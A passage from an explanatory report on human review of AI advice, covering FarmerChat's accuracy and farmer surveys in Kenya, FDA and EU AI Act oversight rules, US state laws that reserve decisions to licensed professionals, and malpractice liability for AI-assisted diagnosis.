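| GPT-4o mini, not fine-tuned | 26.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, 12,000 expert-checked examples | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, 62,000 examples of mixed quality | 23.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, 130,000 examples of mixed quality | 43.8% | 66.2% |

For a typical question with nine expert facts, the original model gave two or three of them and the fine-tuned model gave four or five, so a farmer would still miss about half of what an expert would have included. The fall in precision does not necessarily mean the model made more errors, because a fact that the expert did not mention may still be true. In the third row, adding 50,000 less carefully checked examples left the model with lower recall than before any fine-tuning, which is good evidence for having experts vet the content.

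Singh, Ganesh and colleagues accept the loss of precision because they consider a missing safety precaution or dose riskier than a slightly imprecise recommendation. But a farmer may use a wrong dose, whereas one who gets no dose can look at the label. Their example of a serious contradiction is advice to mix 5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid into each litre of water instead of 0.5 ml, which could damage the crop and pollute the area.

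The software found about three contradictions in the fine-tuned system's answers to 200 pesticide questions and about six in the original models' answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few questions, the fine-tuned system's true contradiction rate could be as high as about 4%.

None of these figures measures the error rate of the service that farmers use. The fine-tuned model answered from memory, while the live service combines fine-tuned models with document retrieval, and the researchers did not compare the two methods. They also tested only English questions about Indian farming, and the models are now several generations old. In a separate blind comparison, agronomists preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to the original's for 203 of 308 questions, but they could not declare a tie. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) points out that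 most tests of farming chatbots use different data and criteria, which makes FarmerChat's scores hard to compare with those of other services.

### What farmers say they do

60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) reports phone interviews with 450 people in Kenya who had used the service at least once that year. Of these, 70% said they had applied its advice in the past 30 days.

The interviewers then asked for details. They reminded each person of their last three questions and asked what they had done about the answers, which the interviewers had not seen. Analysts compared these accounts with what FarmerChat had actually recommended:

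| What users reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Remembered at least one of the questions | 96% |
| Took an action or decision because of the answer | 66% |
| Did something that matched the answer at least partly | 49% |
| Did something that matched the answer completely | About 24% |

The last figure is calculated from the survey's other results. The result ranges from 24% to 70% depending on how "applying advice" is defined. A farmer who bought a supplement for the chickens but ignored the rest of the recommended diet could count as a partial match. In one example of no match, FarmerChat recommended rearing black soldier flies and the farmer reported buying pesticides.

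Nobody visited the farms to check that the farmers had done what they described. Some farmers may have wanted to please the interviewer, and those who had found the service useful may have been more willing to talk. Digital Green provided the list of users, and 51% of those interviewed had been to university or polytechnic, so the results may not apply to farmers with less schooling. Digital Green now says that around 70% of its 1.7 million farmers act on the advice. This can't be right if the 1.7 million includes everyone who has opened the app, because Digital Green also reports that only 56–60% of people who open the new version in its four main markets ask a question.

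The survey also did not measure whether the advice was correct, so it counted a farmer who followed a wrong answer as a success. Nearly all users said that FarmerChat had improved their farming season, which is some evidence against widespread harm. But they could not know how the season would have gone without it, and a farmer who lost part of a crop to bad advice might blame the weather.

Some users seek their own confirmation of the advice. One man told 60 Decibels that before applying recommendations, he checks them with the "agrovet", a shop that sells farm and veterinary supplies.

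### IFPRI's tests and two randomised trials

IFPRI is testing how farmers and extension agents in India and Kenya use FarmerChat. Researchers watch people use it in the field, run workshops and surveys, and check whether its answers are accurate and whether farmers could afford to follow them. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes some early observations. Farmers engaged most with advice that took account of local weather, the crop's growth stage and the products they could buy. Farmers with less education relied on voice, and women benefited from a simpler introduction with help from their peers.

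Farmers trusted the advice more when it agreed with their own experience and with what they had heard from other advisers. Judging advice this way could protect them from strange mistakes in the advice, but it could also lead them to reject good advice that is new to them and accept bad advice that fits their habits. IFPRI has not yet published official results, including those of the accuracy review.

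IFPRI researchers are also leading a randomised trial in Nakuru County, Kenya, which Abate (2025) registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*. It covers about 3,000 farmers in 600 villages. The researchers assigned 150 villages to each of four groups: FarmerChat, a video meant to raise farmers' aspirations, both, or neither. The main outcomes are farmers' use of extension services, their knowledge and adoption of good practices, and their ability to make decisions. The researchers will also measure production, income and food security. The trial runs until March 2027.

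The Ethiopian trial is closer to the question of who should stand between the chatbot and the farmer. Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, plan to compare three groups of kebeles, the country's smallest administrative units:

| Group | Kebeles |
|---|---|
| No introduction to FarmerChat | 105 |
| Extension agents learn to use FarmerChat | 106 |
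| Agents learn to use it and also introduce it to farmers | 106 |

If farmers in the third group do better than those in the second, direct access probably adds something to what a well-informed agent can offer. The trial cannot show whether agents catch FarmerChat's mistakes, because nobody has to review its answers in either group. It is also likely to miss modest effects on income, since it has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in farm revenue only if the rise is about 21% or more. The trial runs until January 2028. Neither trial has posted results or lists crop damage or pesticide poisoning among its outcomes.

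Trials of older digital services suggest that expectations should be modest. *Generative AI and Chatbot-Based Advisory Systems in Agricultural Extension* (Sharma and Dhull, 2026) describes a large randomised evaluation in the Indian state of Odisha that found small average gains in yield and larger gains for farmers hit by bad weather. The gains were smaller than pilot studies had suggested. According to Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, the service tested sent prepared messages instead of generating answers and had a hotline for guidance from local agronomists.

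### When a question reaches a human expert

Other services involve human experts at different stages. India's government launched Bharat-VISTAAR in February 2026 to advise farmers on crops, weather, prices and subsidies. Farmers can use an app or website, or phone a voice assistant called Bharati. The answers draw on data from national research institutes and the weather service. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), an account by the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, does not mention questions being passed to a human expert. The 140 million in its title is roughly the number of farm holdings in India, so it is probably the number of farmers the service could reach, not the number who have used it. Sharma and Dhull found only government statements about the service and no independent evaluation.

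CABI designed its chatbot for extension officers instead of farmers. In late 2024 it held workshops in Kenya and India with about 80 people, many of whom had trained as "plant doctors" to diagnose sick crops. Some of the plant doctors then tried the chatbot at plant clinics in two Kenyan counties. As in Penda's clinics, the chatbot was used for decision support, since the plant doctor can question the farmer and decide whether the chatbot's advice makes sense. CABI reported positive feedback from the officers but gave no figures for the chatbot's accuracy or for how often plant doctors corrected it.

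AgriVoice, a small service in Ghana, is stricter about chemicals. Its developer, Neuralis, says it withholds three sets of pesticide advice until a Ghanaian agronomist has reviewed the doses and safety intervals. Neuralis also says that uncertain questions should go to a named extension officer, because telling farmers to "ask an expert" is useless if nobody is responsible for replying.

| Service | Who normally asks | Human review before the farmer acts |
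|---|---|---|
| FarmerChat through agents | Extension agent | The agent can change the answer |
| FarmerChat app | Farmer | None for each answer |
| Bharat-VISTAAR | Farmer | None described |
| CABI chatbot | Plant doctor | The plant doctor decides |
| AgriVoice | Farmer | Agronomist approves chemical advice in advance, and an officer takes uncertain questions |

Passing difficult questions to experts may be practical even for a large service. India's Kisan Sarathi platform, which connects farmers with experts, has 4,767 scientists and handled 1.92 million questions in its first five years, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). That is an average of fewer than two questions per scientist per week. The scientists have other work, but if FarmerChat had passed on 1% of its 10 million questions, experts would have received 100,000,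 about a twentieth of the number Kisan Sarathi has handled.

### Too few agents and mistakes that repeat

The main argument for letting farmers use the chatbot directly is that most of them will not see an agent. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) puts the ratio at about one agent for every 1,150 farmers in India and one for every 5,000 in Kenya. Indian government agents reach only about 10% of farm households, and they are far more likely to reach large farmers. Shops that sell seeds and chemicals advise some of the farmers whom agents don't reach, but a chatbot with no product to sell may give better advice, even if it is sometimes wrong.

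If every farmer asked one question a month and an agent took five minutes to check each answer, checking would take the typical Indian agent 96 hours a month and the typical Kenyan agent 417 hours, which is more than two full-time jobs. Rajaram reports that about 30% of questions concern pests and diseases. Checking only those would take about 29 hours in India and 125 in Kenya. The Indian agent could just about manage that, but the Kenyan agent would have little time left to visit farms.

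Agents might not catch many of the errors either, since even trained extension officers were less accurate than the Nuru app at diagnosing cassava leaves. They may be better at checking a pesticide dose, which they can compare with the label or an official table. *From Pilots to Proof* (Sirsikar, Mohan and Pradhan, 2026) reports a panel discussion in Bangalore where one AI developer argued that chatbots should be a "co-pilot" and experts should validate the recommendations. Sharma and Dhull propose a human check only for high-stakes advice, which is more realistic given the number of agents.

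The argument for some kind of check is that a chatbot can repeat a mistake to many more farmers than an agent can. An agent who gives the wrong dose misleads some of the farmers in one area. A pest such as fall armyworm attacks many farms at about the same time, so thousands of farmers may ask FarmerChat nearly the same question within a few weeks. If its answers to pesticide questions contained contradictions at the 1.4% rate found in the test of the fine-tuned system, a million such questions would produce 14,000 contradictory answers. Users also pass the advice on to others. In the Kenyan survey, 79% had done so in the previous month, about a third of them to more than ten people.

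A central service can also correct a mistake faster than thousands of agents could. FarmerChat records its questions and answers, so Digital Green could in principle find everyone who was told a wrong dose and send them a correction. But the correction helps only if someone notices the error before farmers spray, and a reviewer who samples one answer in 400 may not see it until the season is over.

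Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) describes a future version of FarmerChat that would compare local prices and help farmers buy what it recommends. World Bank president Ajay Banga has described a similar tool in Uttar Pradesh that lets a farmer photograph a leaf, learn which disease it has and buy an insecticide at the press of a button (IANS's *AI can empower India's farmers, says World Bank chief*, 2026). Buying this way would save farmers a trip to the shop, but it would also bypass the shopkeeper, who for some of them is the last person who might question the advice.

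No published evaluation of FarmerChat has measured how often its advice damaged a crop, wasted a farmer's money or made someone ill. None has compared harm from unreviewed answers with harm from answers that an agent checked first. The trials in Kenya and Ethiopia could provide some of this evidence if the researchers also asked farmers about failed treatments and pesticide accidents, and compared the farmers' accounts with the answers FarmerChat had given.

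## Rules that require a human decision, and who is liable

Digital Green decides for itself which of FarmerChat's answers an expert should check. Companies that sell medical software have less choice, because some laws make human review a condition of selling or using it. A few of these laws allow only a licensed person to make a particular decision. The American and European rules that cover the most products require only that a person be able to review or override the software's output.

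### Software that escapes FDA regulation

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without going through the FDA. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, explains how the agency applies this exemption. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the software must meet four criteria:

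1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations, without replacing their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

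Programs that analyze mammograms, retinal photographs, colonoscopy video or tissue slides fail the first criterion, so they remain devices even if a doctor carefully checks their output. The exemption matters mostly for software that works from text, such as an LLM that reads a patient's notes. Software that advises patients cannot qualify, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules against some lower-risk products.

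To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language what information the software needs, how the maker developed and tested it, and which patients the data came from. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It still counts as a device because the doctor cannot see which parts of the record it used, whether its training cases resemble the doctor's own patients, or what mainly influenced the recommendation.

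The professional also needs enough time to consider other information properly. The FDA notes that automation bias increases in urgent situations, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion. If Penda's AI Consult were sold in the United States, its comments on an unnecessary antibiotic might qualify for the exemption, but an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis would not.

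### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published the new guidance on January 6 to replace its 2022 version. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, but one matters a good deal for diagnosis. Software that gives one answer instead of a list of options still fails the third criterion, although the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A chatbot could therefore give a doctor a single diagnosis without FDA review when the alternatives are highly improbable, as long as the doctor reviews and finalises the diagnosis.

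The FDA gives pairs of examples to show where this leniency ends:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or similar events | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |

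The other change concerns urgent decisions. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the wording that made time-critical software automatically fail the third criterion, but left it in at least one place, perhaps by mistake. On January 29 the FDA issued corrected guidance that deleted such wording from two pages. The change probably has little practical effect, because time-critical software still fails the fourth criterion.

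The exemption depends on whether a professional can review the advice, not on whether reviewers catch its errors. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can understand the basis for a recommendation, but it does not ask how often users correct wrong recommendations. Physicians using CORA, the dermatology system, could read the sources behind each answer, yet they often gave up a correct diagnosis when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

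IDx-DR's maker had to test the program on hundreds of patients before the FDA let it work without a clinician. A text-based tool that a doctor can review may need no trial. This difference makes sense if doctors catch most of the tool's errors. However, correction rates could be estimated for six groups, using planted or natural errors, and in five of them reviewers corrected fewer than half of the errors. Still, requiring a trial of every program that matches a patient's record to a guideline would keep many useful and fairly harmless tools out of clinics.

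### What the EU requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI. Its makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
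- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

None of this obliges a doctor to confirm every diagnosis. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the Act does require two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. Oversight of other systems must suit their risks and level of autonomy. A screening programme that let software clear low-risk mammograms could perhaps comply by having someone monitor the results and suspend automatic clearing if they got worse.

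Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make people aware of the bias falls mainly on the maker, although system design and working conditions also cause it. It also argues that this duty will be hard to enforce. A maker can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. However, another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

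Awareness alone is also a weak remedy. In Qazi's first trial, planted errors misled even physicians who had been trained to question an LLM's answers.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary by van de Sande and two colleagues, who name four conditions for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Article 14 covers knowledge and the power to intervene but does not mention time. The FDA's guidance mentions time, but only to decide which products the agency regulates. Neither text guarantees doctors a minimum time per case.

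### When the European duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which include triaging emergency patients, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices.

The 2028 date applies to devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that this covers the vast majority of medical AI, including diagnostic imaging, but may leave out some low-risk devices that makers certify themselves.

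The amended Act covers products already on the market when the high-risk rules begin only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030. A hospital could therefore be using two similar diagnostic programs in 2029, only one of which has to meet Article 14. The medical device industry wanted the AI requirements to apply only through the existing device laws. The EU rejected this in 2026, but a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would do most of what the industry wanted. Even before the high-risk rules begin, makers of diagnostic AI must follow the medical device regulations.

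### State laws that reserve a decision

Some American states go further and say that a licensed person must make or approve a particular decision. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in effect since August 2025, covers therapy and psychotherapy, including the diagnosis of mental health conditions. Licensed therapists may use AI for administration and for tasks such as preparing notes. They may not let it:

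- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate with clients in a therapeutic way;
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Under the third rule, software may draft the plan but a therapist must approve it, which is professional confirmation in the sense used here. The other three are bans that apply regardless of review. Companies may not offer AI therapy directly to the public, and each violation can cost up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the four rules do not apply to a psychiatrist who uses AI.

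A larger group of state laws governs how health insurers use AI to decide in advance whether to pay for a treatment. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes a Washington law under which only a licensed or qualified health professional may refuse a request for coverage. Insurers there may use AI, but they cannot rely on it alone to deny, delay or limit care. Georgia also allows AI in these decisions if a licensed provider reviews and approves each refusal. California passed a similar restriction in 2024, according to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024).

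These laws require confirmation only when the AI's answer would deprive the patient of care. That is a sensible use of reviewers, because a wrongful refusal can delay treatment, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money. Washington also requires insurers to report how many requests they denied with the help of AI. To judge whether the professionals do more than sign these denials, the state would also need to know how many of the AI's proposed denials they reversed, and how many of those reversals were right.

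Texas gives doctors more freedom. The Texas Legislature allows a practitioner to use AI for diagnosis within the scope of their licence if they review all records created with AI and tell patients they use it. TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law* dates the rule to September 1, 2025. A doctor could comply by reading the AI's diagnosis and then checking the record it wrote, the arrangement most prone to automation bias.

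A Delaware law from April 2026 bars any "nonhuman entity" from holding a licence as a doctor, nurse or physician assistant, or using their titles. As Silverboard and colleagues describe it, the law does not restrict what software a doctor may use. Utah requires insurers' reviewers to exercise medical judgment independent of AI when they refuse care, but it also lets Doctronic's program progress towards renewing prescriptions without a doctor's review.

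### The thyroid nodule and the doctor's responsibility

Requiring a clinician's approval also gives the patient someone to blame. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) argues that the requirement moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but the software flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

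A doctor who accepts the software's warning about a nodule may put the patient through an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor rejects the warning, they have to record the reasons, reassure the patient and justify leaving the nodule alone. They may also be liable for delayed treatment if the software was right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors overrode the software on 1,000 such nodules and 20 turned out to be cancer. The doctors would have spared 980 people a needless biopsy, but any of the other 20 could sue. Doctors who biopsied all 1,000 would be much safer from lawsuits, so the threat of liability can push a careful doctor to accept false alarms.

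Toro-Tobon and colleagues also doubt that clinicians who are already short of time can care for patients and reliably catch the errors of complex software. A Lancet viewpoint, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), similarly argues that time pressure and automation bias often reduce oversight to cursory approval. The FDA's exemption strengthens the BMJ argument. Software can avoid device regulation because a doctor can review its advice, which leaves the doctor to catch errors that an FDA review might have found.

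UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine by Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks and will keep improving. But they argue that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer, because patients differ in their other illnesses, their circumstances and the risks they are willing to take. They say a doctor who departs from the guideline for a good reason must be there to answer for that decision. Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

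The two arguments are largely compatible. Toro-Tobon and colleagues focus mainly on detecting the machine's errors, while Parsons and Rodman focus on what to do after the diagnosis. Even if the software correctly flags the nodule as suspicious, a frail patient of 85 may prefer to leave it alone. A doctor can take responsibility for helping with that choice without guaranteeing that the software works. Parsons and Rodman also reject approval as a formality, since they consider the doctor's ownership real only "when the clinician still reasons about the decision".

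Parsons and Rodman want the doctor to take responsibility for the risk of acting under uncertainty, which includes the risk of an undetected software error. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to making the doctor the final guarantor of the software's safety. These positions conflict when a treatment fails because the software's estimate was wrong and the doctor had no good way of knowing. A fair division would hold the developer responsible for the accuracy of the estimate and the doctor responsible for how they used it. Responsibility would be hard to divide when a more attentive doctor might have noticed the error.

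Parsons and Rodman also claim that clinicians weigh their options differently when they know they will be held responsible for the result. That is plausible when they will see the patient again. But in Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not change the accuracy of their diagnoses. The physicians diagnosed written cases and had no real patients to answer to, so the experiment does not refute the claim about treatment, but it suggests that a rule assigning responsibility will not by itself make doctors better at catching a machine's errors.

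### Following wrong advice, rejecting right advice and never seeing the case

In an ordinary American malpractice case, the patient must show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have, and that this caused the harm. A doctor who follows wrong advice from software is therefore not automatically liable, but cannot escape liability just by blaming it. The outcome depends largely on whether a competent doctor would have noticed the error.

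Courts have had few opportunities to apply this test to diagnostic AI. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026), an essay on blood cancer diagnosis, the law has not settled whether the clinician, the developer or the hospital should answer for an AI-assisted mistake. Researchers have instead asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults a case in which a patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Following AI advice to give standard care therefore looks like the safest legal course.

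Rejecting correct advice may be especially risky legally for a doctor because the software leaves a record of its warning. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the software had flagged the abnormality than if it had also missed it. In the brain bleed case, telling jurors how often the software gave false alarms reduced this effect. A hospital's good records of false alarms could therefore help to defend a doctor who had sensibly ignored a warning. Neither experiment involved a real trial, where jurors would hear expert witnesses and discuss the case.

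As AI diagnosis improves, doctors who reject correct advice could become a larger source of claims than doctors who accept wrong advice, because more of the advice will be correct.

If no clinician saw the case, there is no individual judgment to call negligent. The patient may have a claim against the clinic for choosing or running the system badly, or against the developer for selling a defective product. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, so patients can seek compensation from the developer without proving negligence. They generally have to show, however, that the software was defective and caused the harm. A single missed diagnosis would not prove a defect, since every test misses some cases.

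Some systems put a doctor's name on decisions the doctor never saw, as Doctronic does with its prescriptions. If a decision is wrong, that doctor could be the easiest person for the patient to identify and also the one who had the least chance to prevent the mistake.

### Oversight after installation

Oversight requires someone to check individual cases and to notice if a program becomes less accurate over time. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment failed to notice such a decline.

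Hospitals may be doing little to make up for this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of AI in clinical use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist for managing such systems from design to maintenance.

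Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes" once software goes live is stronger than the evidence supports. The 12 studies may have left out oversight that existed, particularly if they were about how well the software worked. Doctors at those hospitals may also have reviewed every result, which is different from monitoring the system as a whole. Even if the 12 were a random sample of such projects, the true share reporting formal oversight could plausibly be as high as about 22%, because at that rate a sample of 12 would include none about one time in 20.

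The result is still worrying, because regulators are relying more on how products perform after launch. According to Yesil, Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration increasingly requires makers to track real-world performance. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect malfunctions, but a doctor who sees a few dozen results a week cannot do that without figures from many patients. American software that qualifies for the Cures Act exemption is also outside the FDA's system for reporting faulty devices, so a hospital may be the only organisation able to notice a pattern of errors.

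Monitoring doesn't have to cost much. Specialists checked Google's eye-screening program in India by regrading photographs from fewer than one in 100 of its patients, and a health service can use a sample like that to tell whether a program still works.

### Licensed pesticide advisers and unlicensed apps

Agriculture has a few similar rules. In California, anyone who recommends pesticides for agricultural use, including a salesperson who visits farms, generally needs a state licence as a pest control adviser. Applicants must have relevant education and pass an exam. Advisers must put each recommendation in writing, sign it and give the grower a copy, so a grower whose crop is damaged knows who gave the advice.

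Growers in California can choose most pesticides without consulting a licensed adviser, so a professional does not confirm every spray, though growers need a permit from a county official for the most hazardous products. The state designed its licensing system for human advisers, and it is unclear how the rules would apply to a company whose app identifies a disease and recommends a product. If the company had to employ a licensed adviser to sign every recommendation, it would face the same choice as a hospital between having each one reviewed carefully and having it signed with little review.

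Most farming apps seem to face no comparable requirement. The EU's list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes school admissions, credit scores and emergency triage but nothing about crops, so an app that diagnoses plant disease would not normally have to meet Article 14. Official confirmation is compulsory for certain regulated pests, but a farmer whose crop has ordinary late blight can act on an app's advice at once. AgriVoice's developer voluntarily withholds some pesticide advice until an agronomist approves it.

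Farmers also carry more of the legal risk than patients do. A patient who takes the wrong dose of a prescribed drug can complain about the prescriber or the pharmacist. In the United States, it is illegal to use a pesticide in a way its label does not allow, so a farmer who sprays ten times the permitted dose on an app's advice may lose the crop and also be the one who broke the law.
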